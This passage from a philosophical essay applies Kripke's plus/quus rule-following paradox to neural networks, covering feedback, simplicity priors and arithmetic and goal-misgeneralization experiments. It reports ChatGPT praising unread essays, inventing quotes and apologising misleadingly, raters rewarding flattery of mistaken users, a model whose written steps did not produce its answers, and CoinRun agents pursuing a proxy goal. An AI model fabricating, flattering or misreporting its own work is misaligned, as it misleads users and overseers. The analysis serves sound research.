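Kripke's sceptical solution replaces facts about meaning with a community's practice of agreeing with and correcting its members. Stone and Stojnić do not claim that chatbots take part in such practices. On David Lewis's standard account, people must coordinate intentionally to take part in a convention. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves because they accord with the rules, even though the program does not follow them intentionally. According with the rules may be enough to give a chatbot's sentences meaning, but the sceptical solution also requires people who can disagree with the next answer.

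During pre-training, nobody can correct the model. The training text contains many examples of people correcting each other, but the model only learns to predict that text.

Users can correct a chatbot in conversation. Stone and Stojnić discuss an exchange that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025, in which ChatGPT praised essays it had not retrieved and quoted lines she had never written. When she objected, it produced an apology and withdrew some of its claims, but the apology still falsely implied that it had read some of the essays. Her corrections became part of the text the model was responding to but left its weights unchanged, so a new conversation would begin as though she had never objected. Koch similarly argues that if a chatbot picks up a name from a user, it acquires the name's reference only for that chat, unless the developer later uses the conversation for training.

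Retraining on feedback is more like teaching in that it changes the weights. But developers usually use people's judgments to train a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which outputs raters would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to score well on it, so the raters don't judge each answer that shapes the chatbot. Their judgments are finite, and rival reward models fit them. If raters compared only answers to sums of numbers below 57, a reward model that rewards addition and one that rewards quus would fit equally well. Developers can eliminate some rivals by collecting more judgments, but the record will always be finite.

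Kripke's solution requires people to keep checking answers. It does not require a fact that selects addition, so the objection that the record of corrections fails to select it is not decisive. A model whose developer keeps responding to mistakes comes closer to meeting Kripke's requirement than one that a company releases and never changes.

Correcting a model still differs from correcting a person in two ways. A pupil is the same person after a correction, but retraining produces a new set of weights, and the company may keep the old set in service. It is unclear whether anyone has corrected the old model or merely made a better one. The feedback may also reward the wrong thing. Stone and Stojnić cite research in which raters often preferred answers that supported a mistaken user over answers that disappointed them. Such feedback would weaken the distinction between seeming right and being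 right, which correction is supposed to maintain.

Lederman and Mahowald note that models produce apparently meaningful text before any training on feedback, so it would be too strong to say that their sentences have no meaning without it. Feedback matters more to whether a model counts as following a rule, though under the sceptical solution a model can qualify surprisingly easily. A language model that adds reliably passes the test that Kripke applied to Jones. The small network fails it because its "5" is a bizarre mistake. Its users would probably stop saying that it adds, rather than say that it adds badly.

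### The limits of borrowed meaning

Words that a model inherits from people can be no more determinate in meaning than they were when people used them. If "plus" means addition in English, it also means addition in the model's outputs, at least in the sense that those outputs are about addition. But if the meaning sceptic is right that people's words have no determinate meaning, then the model's words have none to inherit.

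Chains of use explain how reference passes from one speaker to another, but not how the first speakers gave a word one meaning rather than a rival one. The usual account of names begins with someone pointing at a person. Nobody can point at addition rather than quus, because a demonstration covers only finitely many sums, and a definition would restart the regress that began with "count".

For everyday sums, this gives a model's equations the same status as a person's, whatever that is. Their status could differ for very long calculations. The longest factors that fit in a million-token window have almost 250,000 digits each. A person multiplying them by the method taught in school would need about 250,000² = 62.5 billion single-digit multiplications, which would take nearly 2,000 years at one per second without a break. If "×" got its meaning only from each person's own dispositions, these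 could not rule out a rival to multiplication that differed from it only for numbers this large, and a model could produce answers on which the two disagree. A team of 2,000 people could share the work and finish in about a year, so a community's dispositions would rule out some rivals that no individual's could.

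## Whether simplicity can rule out the rival standards

Many people first respond to the meaning sceptic that quus is just addition with a pointless clause attached, so "+" surely means plus, which is simpler. Some of the theories already discussed also depend on preferring the simpler function. Millikan has to treat the quoverfly's exception as an added complication, and an interpretationist needs a reason to prefer a plain function with some mistakes to an odd function with none.

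Learning theorists treat simplicity, measured by description length, as a reason to expect one function rather than another. A view that many philosophers attribute to David Lewis gives simplicity a larger role. On this view, a word means one property rather than another partly because the first is more natural.

### Why examples are not enough

A function with seven binary inputs and one binary output has 2^7 = 128 possible input combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. If a learner sees the correct output for 64 of the combinations, each of the other 64 outputs could still be 0 or 1. That leaves 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, functions that fit the examples perfectly.

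The problem is worse for the small adding network. There are 10,000 pairs of whole numbers below 100, and in 3,249 of them both numbers are below 57. If each of the other 6,751 pairs could have any answer from 0 to 198, then 199^6,751 functions (roughly 10^15,520), including quus, match addition on every training example.

The *no-free-lunch theorems* show how little can be learned from examples alone. If every possible target function is equally likely, the examples contain no errors, and learners are scored only on unseen inputs, then every learning method has the same expected accuracy. The proof is short when the outputs are 0 and 1. For any unseen input, half of the functions that fit the examples give 1 and half give 0, so any prediction is right for exactly half of them. In the adding task, a learner that always gives the sum and a learner that always answers 5 would each be right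 on one unseen pair in 199, on average.

The argument depends mostly on the first assumption, which hardly anyone believes. Dropping it means treating some functions as more likely than others. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) concludes that every learning method needs an *inductive bias*, a preference among the functions that fit its data, which helps in some circumstances and hurts in others. He adds that the exact theorem depends on the learning problem and the definition of success, and that weak enough definitions allow exceptions.

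### Simplicity in bits

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general preference for hypotheses with short descriptions. In a simplified version, a hypothesis whose shortest description is L bits long has a prior probability proportional to 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programming language has addition as a basic operation and describes plus in 20 bits. To describe quus, it needs the same 20 bits, 14 more for the test "if both are less than … and otherwise", 6 for the number 57 (111001 in binary) and 3 for the number 5 (101). The total is 43 bits, so the prior odds in favour of plus are

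2^−20 / 2^−43 = 2^23 ≈ 8.4 million to 1

Bayes' theorem gives the odds after the learner has seen some examples:

odds after = prior odds × P(examples | plus) / P(examples | quus)

Both functions predict every sum below 57 with certainty, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds never change, however many such sums the learner sees. Similar rivals can have any threshold from 57 to 63, which takes 6 bits, and any fixed answer from 0 to 7, which takes 3. That makes 56 rivals of 43 bits each, and the odds in favor of plus over all of them combined are still about 150,000 to 1.

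Most of the other functions that fit the examples have no short description. Writing out an arbitrary answer for each of the 6,751 remaining pairs would take about 51,500 bits.

### Changing the language

Now suppose another programming language has quus as its basic operation and has to define addition. It can use the column method taught in school, which adds only single digits and a carry, because quus gives the usual answers for numbers that small. Say this definition of plus takes 50 bits in total.

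| Basic operation of the language | Bits for plus | Bits for quus | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20 | 43 | 8.4 million to 1 for plus |
| Quus | 50 | 20 | 1.1 billion to 1 for quus |

There is a limit to how much a change of language can do. Any description in one general-purpose language becomes a description in another if we put a translator in front of it. If L_A(f) and L_B(f) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of f in two languages, then

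L_B(f) ≤ L_A(f) + c

where c is the length of the translator and is the same for every function. This result is the *invariance theorem*. In the example, 30 bits are enough to translate from the first language to the second, and 23 bits are enough to translate back. Changing between these languages therefore cannot reverse a gap of more than 53 bits. The arbitrary rival with 51,500 bits loses in both. Quus is only 23 bits behind plus in the first language, so its ranking can change, and does.

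The sceptic's rivals will generally be close in simplicity to the intended standard, since people can only state short ones. Simplicity, measured in any ordinary language, therefore rules out nearly all of the 10^15,520 functions, but it is least reliable against the few that philosophers discuss.

Sterkenburg warns that the constant in "up to a constant" can matter. If we fix two languages and describe longer and longer sequences, the difference in description length per symbol shrinks to zero. But if we fix the sequence first and then choose the languages, the difference can be as large as we like. He also points out that every computable method of prediction favours short descriptions in some language. We therefore learn nothing from hearing that a method prefers simple hypotheses until we know how it measures simplicity.

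### Which functions networks favour

For neural networks, researchers can measure the preference directly. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied the seven-input functions described above. They gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs.

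The probability that the network computed a given function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. These two effects nearly cancel, so the network was about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity. A function chosen uniformly at random, by contrast, is almost always complex.

Mingard and colleagues tested whether this bias explains why networks generalise well by weakening it, drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained networks with the stronger and weaker bias on 64 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, the network with the stronger bias made far fewer mistakes. On very complex targets, both did badly. A method that chose at random among the functions fitting the examples did no better than chance. Even the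 weakened network gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but this did not offset the far greater number of complex functions. Small networks trained on photographs and handwritten digits showed a similar pattern.

The experimenters studied only classification, could not make the bias toward simplicity much stronger than usual, and could not do the full calculation for the image tasks because those tasks were too large. They expect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases other than simplicity.

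Later work broadly supports the finding but adds exceptions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that most settings of a network's weights produce simple functions before any training. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping the weights small, which developers often do to stop a network memorising its data, in itself very strongly favours functions that short programs can compute. However, *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes networks with specialised components that favour complex functions. It also describes research in which transformers were so strongly biased towards simple functions that they failed to learn from certain noisy data.

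Sterkenburg doubts that these results reveal a universal kind of simplicity. Mingard and colleagues compared their networks with one compression method, although they report that other measures give similar results. He thinks the useful question is which kinds of data this particular preference suits.

The experiments do establish which functions a network tends to learn when many functions fit its examples. For the small adding network, the question is whether addition counts as simple *for that architecture*, and the answer can depend on details of the design. For instance, Barman and colleagues found that marking digit positions differently let a model add longer numbers than before. They describe the change as an inductive bias on how the model extends its examples.

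The network's bias is a poor standard of correctness. If the correct function is the one that the bias selects from the training data, then any function the network learns is correct, because its bias, its data and its starting weights produced it. We could instead train the network many times and treat the most common result as the standard, so that an unusual run could be wrong. But in the experiments by Mingard and colleagues, the networks with the stronger bias most often learned a function simpler than the target, so a run that learned the target exactly would count as a mistake.

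### Learning in the limit

A learner might not need to favour the right function at the start if more examples would eventually correct it. A learner succeeds *in the limit* if it eventually settles on the right hypothesis and never changes it. It doesn't have to detect when it has settled.

Some questions can be answered with at most one change of mind. An engineer could start with the hypothesis that a network adds every pair of numbers correctly, test the pairs one at a time, and give up the hypothesis at the first wrong sum. She is right from the beginning if the network always adds correctly, and otherwise she will be right once she finds a wrong sum.

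A learner can choose among many functions by listing them and always adopting the first one that fits every case seen so far. If the right function is on the list, only finitely many wrong ones come before it. Each of those fails at some point, provided that the learner eventually sees every case, so even a learner that lists quus first will end up adopting addition.

A related theorem limits the cost of a poor starting preference. Suppose a predictor averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, giving hypothesis i an initial weight of w(i) and adjusting the weights as results come in. Its loss on each case is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. Because the average always includes the contribution of hypothesis i,

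total loss of the average ≤ total loss of hypothesis i − log₂ w(i)

If the weights are exactly 2^−L, a learner using the first language loses at most 20 bits more than someone who knew from the start that the function was addition, and a learner using the quus language loses at most 50 more. The wrong language therefore adds at most 30 bits to this bound, however many cases the learner sees.

However, no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of Hilary Putnam's proof. For any computable method that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, a program can calculate the method's prediction at each step and continue the sequence with a digit to which the method gave a probability of at most one half. The method never learns to predict the resulting sequence.

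Barman and colleagues raise a different objection to using learning in the limit against Kripke. The argument depends on the learner's terms keeping a constant meaning as the cases accumulate, which is what the sceptic disputes. An engineer who tests whether a network adds correctly must still mean addition by "adds" when she reaches 68 + 57. If she meant quus, an output of 5 would agree with her hypothesis and 125 would refute it. This objection seems right. Learning in the limit can deal with underdetermination about what a network does, but only for a learner whose hypotheses already have a definite meaning.

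Barman and colleagues also cite a theorem that some universal claims cannot be learned with one change of mind if a model gives roughly equal probability to continuations outside its training data. The theorem adds less to their case because it may not apply to a network with a strong bias towards simple functions, which favours some continuations over others.

### Kripke's reply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the simplicity of the addition hypothesis among the candidate facts that Kripke considers and rejects. He replies that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses, but it cannot explain what the hypotheses mean or give them a fact to be about. He gives the example of two theories of electrons that both fit all the experimental results. People may reasonably prefer the simpler theory because they cannot observe electrons directly. A being who could see the facts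 about electrons would not need simplicity to choose between the theories. But the sceptic claims that even such a being, looking at everything about a speaker, would find nothing that made "+" mean plus and not quus.

Odds of 8.4 million to 1 are impressive only if there is a fact about which function the speaker means, because otherwise there is nothing for the odds to be about.

The reply also applies to the bit counts. The first language in the example assigns plus a length of 20 bits because its basic operation is addition. The sceptic will ask what makes that operation addition rather than quus, since every program anyone has run in the language may fit both. If we cite the language's manual, the sceptic can ask the same question about what its words mean.

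### Naturalness as part of what fixes meaning

A follower of Lewis can accept Kripke's point about evidence and still hold that simplicity matters. On this view, the naturalness of addition is part of the fact that the sceptic asked for, rather than evidence for some further fact about what "+" means.

Lewis set out his account of natural properties in his 1983 paper *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. He faced the language problem because he wanted to define the laws of nature as the regularities in the simplest and most informative system of truths. Any theory, however complicated, can be stated simply in a suitable vocabulary. We can invent a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true, and then state the theory as "everything is F". Lewis's remedy was to compare theories only in a vocabulary whose basic terms name *perfectly natural* properties,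 so that the world would determine the language in which we measure simplicity.

Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, explains how this becomes a theory of meaning. Fundamental physics is the best guide to which properties are perfectly natural. Other properties are less natural the longer their shortest definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. For example, if positive charge and a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, having both is slightly less natural because its definition needs an "and". The correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances the naturalness of the meanings it assigns with fit to how people use their sentences. Philosophers call a property a *reference magnet* if its naturalness makes it the correct meaning when several candidates fit use equally well.

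Williams illustrates this with the word "mass" as physicists used it before the twentieth century. Hartry Field argued that their use fitted two quantities equally well, rest mass and a quantity that also includes energy of motion, so the word's reference was indeterminate. If rest mass is more natural, Newton's word referred to rest mass, even though Newton could not have distinguished the two.

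Naturalness could settle the meaning of "+" in the same way. Addition has a short definition in terms of counting up by one:

x + 0 = x

x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

Quus needs those two lines and an exception, so addition is more natural on this measure. The definition of addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers and allows for a speaker's mistakes, which meets two of Kripke's demands. The sceptic might say that Lewis meant something else by "natural". That does not affect the proposal, because an interpretation's correctness depends on how natural its meanings are, whether or not anyone has a word for naturalness.

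Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, asks why we should stipulate that the real grammar of a language is the one with the most natural meanings rather than the one with the second-most natural. Williams's account suggests an answer. Lewis already held, before he introduced natural properties, that the best grammar for a language determines what its words mean, where "best" has the same sense as for any other theory. Natural properties only made one part of that standard, simplicity, more objective. This would also explain why simplicity is good evidence about meaning. Lewis's view is still a substantial assumption, but it does not depend on anyone's prior grasp of addition.

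It is less clear that physics can rank mathematical functions. *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* notes that philosophers disagree about whether naturalness applies even to logical words. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson points out that people generalise easily about colours, which are not fundamental in physics. He argues that what matters for meaning is how reasonable it is to generalise about a property. On his reading of Lewis, a person's words get their meaning from the beliefs a charitable interpreter should attribute to that person, and naturalness affects which beliefs those are by affecting what it is reasonable to believe. Chalmers finds the idea of reference magnets interesting but sees little reason to accept versions on which the world fixes content largely independently of how people think.

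Schwarz gives naturalness a smaller role in language. On this view, naturalness directly settles the meaning only of sentences too long for anyone to use. Their meaning is given by the most natural extrapolation from the sentences people do use. These are exactly the sentences that a person's dispositions don't cover. If this works, it excludes rivals to addition that differ from addition only for numbers too long to read.

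These proposals are harder to apply to the small adding network. On Weatherson's reading, naturalness affects meaning through beliefs, and a network that only adds probably has none. The result of the direct version depends on what an interpretation has to fit. If it has to fit only the training examples, plus and quus fit equally well, and plus is chosen because it is more natural. But if it has to fit everything the network would output, and the network gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more, then plus is wrong on 6,751 of the 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. Quus is right on all of them and takes only 23 more bits to specify. Choosing plus would then require a very strong preference for natural functions.

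Naturalness can even favour a standard that counts a mistake as correct. Smith adds in columns but forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. In a language that works digit by digit, his procedure has a shorter description than addition and fits his answers better. To say that Smith means addition, we have to require the interpretation to fit something besides his own answers, such as how his teachers use "+".

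## Behavioural tests on cases where the standards disagree

Simplicity can be a reason to favour one function over its rivals, but running a system shows which function it matches. A test uses an input for which two standards require different outputs, and compares the system's output with both. For the small adding network, 68 + 57 distinguishes plus from quus, but 20 + 30 does not. An output of 115 for 68 + 57 would match neither function, but it would match the answer of Smith, who forgets to carry.

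Many published tests name only one standard and count how often a model meets it. A low score shows that the model doesn't compute the function that standard specifies, but not what it computes instead. For example, Barman and colleagues trained one of Alibaba's small Qwen models on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. It got 76 per cent of such sums exactly right, but none of the sums of numbers with 21 or 22 digits. The score of zero doesn't show whether the wrong answers followed any pattern.

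A model's wrong answers can be less orderly than the ones quus would give. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes a tiny language model that learned from every two-digit sum but failed on three-digit ones. The failure had several parts, and even after a repair corrected the upper digits, the model could still get the lower digits wrong.

### Solving, abstracting and transferring

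A correct answer to a single word problem fits many formulas. Suppose Janet's hens lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. She earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18 a day. But 16 + 2 is also 18, so a model that added the first and last numbers would also get this problem right. One can separate the two formulas by keeping the problem's structure and changing the numbers. If a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each, it earns $3,485 by the first formula and $364 by the second.

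Barman and colleagues built 214 pairs of this kind from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They gave them to ten open-weight models (anyone can download the weights), which had between 135 million and 70 billion weights, and scored each model on three tasks. In direct solving, the model answered the second problem of the pair. In abstraction, it wrote a formula for the first problem, using letters the experimenters had assigned to the quantities. In transfer, it received its own formula and the second problem's numbers and had to work out the answer.

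Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B were almost equal at direct solving, scoring 91.6 and 90.2 per cent. At transfer, Qwen3-32B scored 86.9 per cent and Qwen3-8B scored 72.0 per cent. The direct-solving scores therefore did not reflect a difference of about 15 points in how reliably the models could write a general formula and use it.

Transfer scores fell sharply when the experimenters raised the largest quantity in each problem to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B dropped to 43.5 per cent and Qwen3-8B to 30.4 per cent, while OLMo-2-32B got nothing right. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent, although it wrote the right formula for more than 85 per cent of the original problems.

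These falls are better evidence about calculation than about rival formulas. Qwen3-32B wrote 191 correct formulas in both conditions. It reached the right number from 181 of them with ordinary quantities but from only 90 with very large ones. Having the formula made little difference, since the model scored 45.3 per cent when given the large numbers with their labels but no formula. The experimenters obtained these scores with the Qwen models' extended reasoning switched off and every answer limited to 1,024 tokens, and they rejected rounded answers to problems whose exact answer was a fraction with no finite decimal form.

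On an easier test of 190 addition and subtraction problems, Qwen3-8B got 90.0 per cent of the numerical answers right but only 64.7 per cent of the formulas. The scoring method can affect this comparison, because formulas had to match the reference exactly and an equivalent formula written differently could count as wrong. Some smaller models did better on formulas than on numbers after seeing five examples.

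### Correct sums from incorrect steps

Sometimes two standards agree on the final answer but differ on how to reach it. Barman and colleagues gave models a recursive rule for addition, which a model applies repeatedly to its own result. At each step, the model must add the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, write down one digit of the answer, and remove the digits it has used. For 95 + 17, a model following the rule writes 2 and carries 1, then writes 1 and carries 1, and finally puts the last carry in front to get 112. The experimenters asked the models for every step as well as the sum.

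Adding longer numbers takes more steps but no new rule. Yet Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right at five digits and 39 at 35 digits, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 to none.

Qwen3-32B got 90 five-digit sums right but recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of them. Across all the lengths tested, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result its last recorded step would give. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote 0 as the answer digit at every step and ended with a record that gives 100,000, but then correctly answered 96,460.

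The model cannot have got that answer by carrying out the steps it wrote down. Its correct sums are still correct by the standard of addition, but they are not evidence that it followed the supplied rule. The rule seems to have helped anyway. At 35 digits, Qwen3-32B got 39 sums right with the rule, 26 when asked for the answer alone, and 14 when asked to work step by step in its own way. We cannot tell from a written record how the model's internal workings produced the answers.

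This kind of mismatch is even harder to detect with yes-or-no questions, because a model can guess and be right half the time. In 500 geometry problems, the experimenters stated a rule, such as how to test whether three points lie on a line, and checked the working behind every correct answer. OLMo-2-32B gave the right answer in 57.4 per cent of problems but had sound working in only 17.6 per cent. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 66.2 and 64.8 per cent.

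### Addition in unfamiliar symbols

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, looked for signs that a model follows a general rule for addition rather than matching familiar patterns. They argued that a model following the rule should give the same answer to A + B and B + A, should not get better as numbers get longer, and should still add correctly when other symbols replace the digits.

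In the symbol test, u stood for 0, d for 1, a for 2 and so on. The prompt gave all 55 sums of two symbols, instructions for carrying and two worked examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, got 99.81 per cent of ordinary sums right and 7.51 per cent of the symbolic ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that reasons at length before answering, got 99.16 per cent of ordinary sums right and 55.99 per cent of the symbolic ones. Yan and colleagues concluded that language models add by pattern matching. The gap between the two models' symbolic scores is a reason not to expect similarly low scores from later systems, most of which also reason at length.

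The symbol test also may not bear on what "+" means when a model uses ordinary digits. Plus and quus are functions on numbers, and they give different answers in any notation. A person who adds well might make many mistakes with an unfamiliar table of 55 sums, and nobody would conclude that the person had meant something else by "+". The low scores do rule out that these models had a skill at addition that carried over freely to any notation.

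Training examples that all use ordinary digits fit both "add" and "add when the numbers are in ordinary digits". These two standards give different results for sums written in symbols instead of digits. Yan and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight Qwen model on sums in digits, and it then got 97.17 per cent of such sums right but none of the symbolic ones. When they trained the same model on symbolic sums instead, it got 30.66 per cent of those right and lost the ability to add in digits, though it had scored 83 per cent on digit sums before. In both cases the model's behaviour was closer to adding only in the notation it was trained on.

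### Current models, with and without tools

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several 2025 frontier models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and give just the answer. Every model that worked without tools, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell well below 100 per cent accuracy as the numbers grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, usually by writing a short program, though it still made errors when it didn't use the program or copied the result wrongly. When the program does the adding, the score measures the model and tool together.

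By late 2026, the best models could add 100-digit numbers without tools. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems on 31 October 2026, allowing up to 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer together. The problems were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The table shows some of the models' results on the longer sums, with 20 problems at each length.

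| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | All 220 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 199 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 149 |

The top three models got every product right. Most failures by the open-weight models, and 9 of the 13 by Gemini 4 Argon, happened because the model ran out of tokens. An unfinished answer gives little evidence of a rival function. The seven errors by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were finished answers, each giving a wrong number in the same form as the model's correct ones.

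GPT-6.1 Sol missed two sums at 300 digits and one at 1,000 but got the other 37 at those lengths right, so a simple rival standard with a cut-off does not explain its errors. But Mohsenvand ran each model only once per problem, so we cannot tell whether it would miss the same three sums again.

### A slip or another rule

A wrong answer to an addition problem can often be described either as a slip in computing addition or as the output of a system that computes some other function. Bie and colleagues classed many errors as misalignments, in which a model seems to shift one number sideways before adding. If it shifts 555,555 one place to the left and adds 123,456, it gets 5,679,006. This is a mistake in computing A + B and also the exact value of 10A + B.

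The other common error in their data was a "close carry", in which a model carries 1 from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10. Together, the two types covered 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. This is good evidence that the errors are not arbitrary. But the classification already assumes that addition is the standard, because it uses the rules of long addition to determine what a column adds up to and whether a carry is missing.

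One might hope to identify slips without assuming a standard by checking whether they are random. Bie and colleagues proposed that a model has the same small chance p of going wrong at every close carry, whatever happened at the others. It would then get a sum with n close carries right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were 2 per cent, the model would get about 74 per cent of sums with 15 close carries right. The pattern of first errors in such sums fitted this proposal closely for some models, though several made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry. But the comparison was across different sums, so a function that always goes wrong on the same scattered set of sums could produce the same pattern.

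Repeating each sum gives better evidence. Yan and colleagues sampled ten answers for each order of 50,000 pairs of numbers. For 1,771 pairs, Llama-3.3-70B was right in one order and wrong in the other in all ten samples. Suppose instead that its errors were independent slips and equally likely in both orders. If the chance of an error is e, the probability of such a result for one pair is

2 · e¹⁰ · (1 − e)¹⁰

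which is never more than about 1 in 524,000. Among 50,000 pairs, we would expect fewer than one. Llama-3.3-70B therefore had stable errors that depended on the order of the numbers. Other models had far fewer, and Qwen2.5-72B had 25.

Stability does not show that an error is correct by another rule. Smith forgets to carry every time, and most people would still say that he adds badly. Asking whether errors follow the pattern we would expect from someone who knows the rule does not help much either, because those expectations can be wrong. Yan and colleagues took it as a sign of pattern matching that some models became more accurate as numbers grew longer. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Their explanation was that GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter group at the end, which may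 make it harder to line up the columns. A clerk who copied numbers in groups of three might have the same trouble while following the rules of addition.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly surprising result. Three versions of a model did worst on sums that looked as if they would produce a long chain of carries but didn't, getting 65.6 to 73.8 per cent of them right. They got 96.8 to 100 per cent right on sums that carry through every column, which should produce the most errors if carrying were the hard part.

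A more useful approach is to state a rival procedure in advance and check whether it predicts which sums go wrong. A language model usually writes the leading digit of a sum before it has written the columns to the right, which might produce a carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models look only one column ahead. This is enough for 147 + 291, where the middle digits add to 13 and produce a carry, but not for 147 + 256, where they add to 9 and the carry depends on the last column. The models tested struggled on sums that needed more than one column of lookahead. The one-column procedure explains their errors better than an accuracy score does, but it can still be read as a faulty method of addition or as a correct method for a slightly different function.

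Letting a model write out its intermediate steps can also be informative. Barman and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B lists of up to five operations to apply to small whole numbers. It got 99.6 per cent of the individual calculations right on their own, so if its errors were independent it would get about 98 per cent of five-operation lists right. It scored 27.5 per cent when it had to give the final answer immediately and 97.2 per cent when it could write down each intermediate result. Anyone who concludes that the model was computing the right function all along, but lacked working space, is treating the written condition as the normal one because it gives the wanted answers. Appeals to ideal conditions risk the same circularity.

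The same difficulty affects correct answers. If a network outputs 125 for 68 + 57, someone who interprets its "+" as quus can call the output an error. The output rules out quus as a description of what the network did, but not as the standard it should have met, unless we already know that the output was not an error.

### Shape against texture

Standards of correctness can also conflict for image classifiers. In ordinary photographs, an animal with the outline of a cat also has the fur of a cat, so a classifier that learned from such photographs could rely on either. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures in which outline and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They showed these to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

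Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape in 95.9 per cent of cases, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, and 17.2 per cent for VGG-16, another network. These percentages leave out a substantial share of answers that matched neither. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random artworks, so that texture no longer indicated the category, its percentage rose to 81. The preference for texture therefore came from the training images and not from the design of the network alone.

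Later work questioned whether the pictures tested shape and texture fairly. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) points out that they seem to contain much more texture than shape, partly because the texture fills the background. As the experimenters faded the background from white to the original texture, ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the textures kept colours and pieces of outline from their source objects, and that people answered by clicking on icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

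These are serious objections to the claim that the networks have a general preference for texture, but the networks did mostly choose the texture category on those pictures. A conflict between two standards isolates the difference between them only if nothing else about the input favours one side, and this is much harder to arrange for pictures than for sums.

There is also no obvious correct answer for an image of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. The people who labelled ImageNet never had to decide such a case, and Geirhos and colleagues told their participants that "There is no right or wrong answer". Calling a preference for texture a *bias* treats human habits as the standard. That is reasonable for a system meant to sort pictures as people do, but it doesn't follow from the pictures themselves.

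### The coin and the wall

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and tries to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents (programs that learn from rewards) trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. "Reach the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same rewards. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level.

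This experiment deals with slips better than most arithmetic tests do. An agent that dies or gets stuck has failed by both standards, and the experimenters counted those cases separately. An agent that avoids every enemy, passes the coin and reaches the far wall has done something difficult that serves only one of the two goals, so its behaviour is hard to explain as a clumsy attempt to get the coin.

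The number of coins collected would have been a poor measure. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a program that chose at random between ways of moving right still got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's behaviour was more revealing, because the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the training levels were changed slightly, so that the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent went on to seek it anywhere in a level. "Go to the right" no longer describes this agent. But reaching the coin also ends the game, so "reach the coin" and "end the game" would have earned the same rewards, and moving the coin does not separate these two goals. A further test could include a coin that does not end the game and another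 object that does.

### How much a passed test excludes

A single well-chosen input can eliminate many rivals. If a network reliably gives 125 as the answer to 68 + 57, it doesn't compute quus, or any function that switches to 5 at a threshold of 68 or less. A correct sum of two 1,000-digit numbers excludes much higher thresholds. Neither result excludes a function that differs from addition on only one other pair of numbers.

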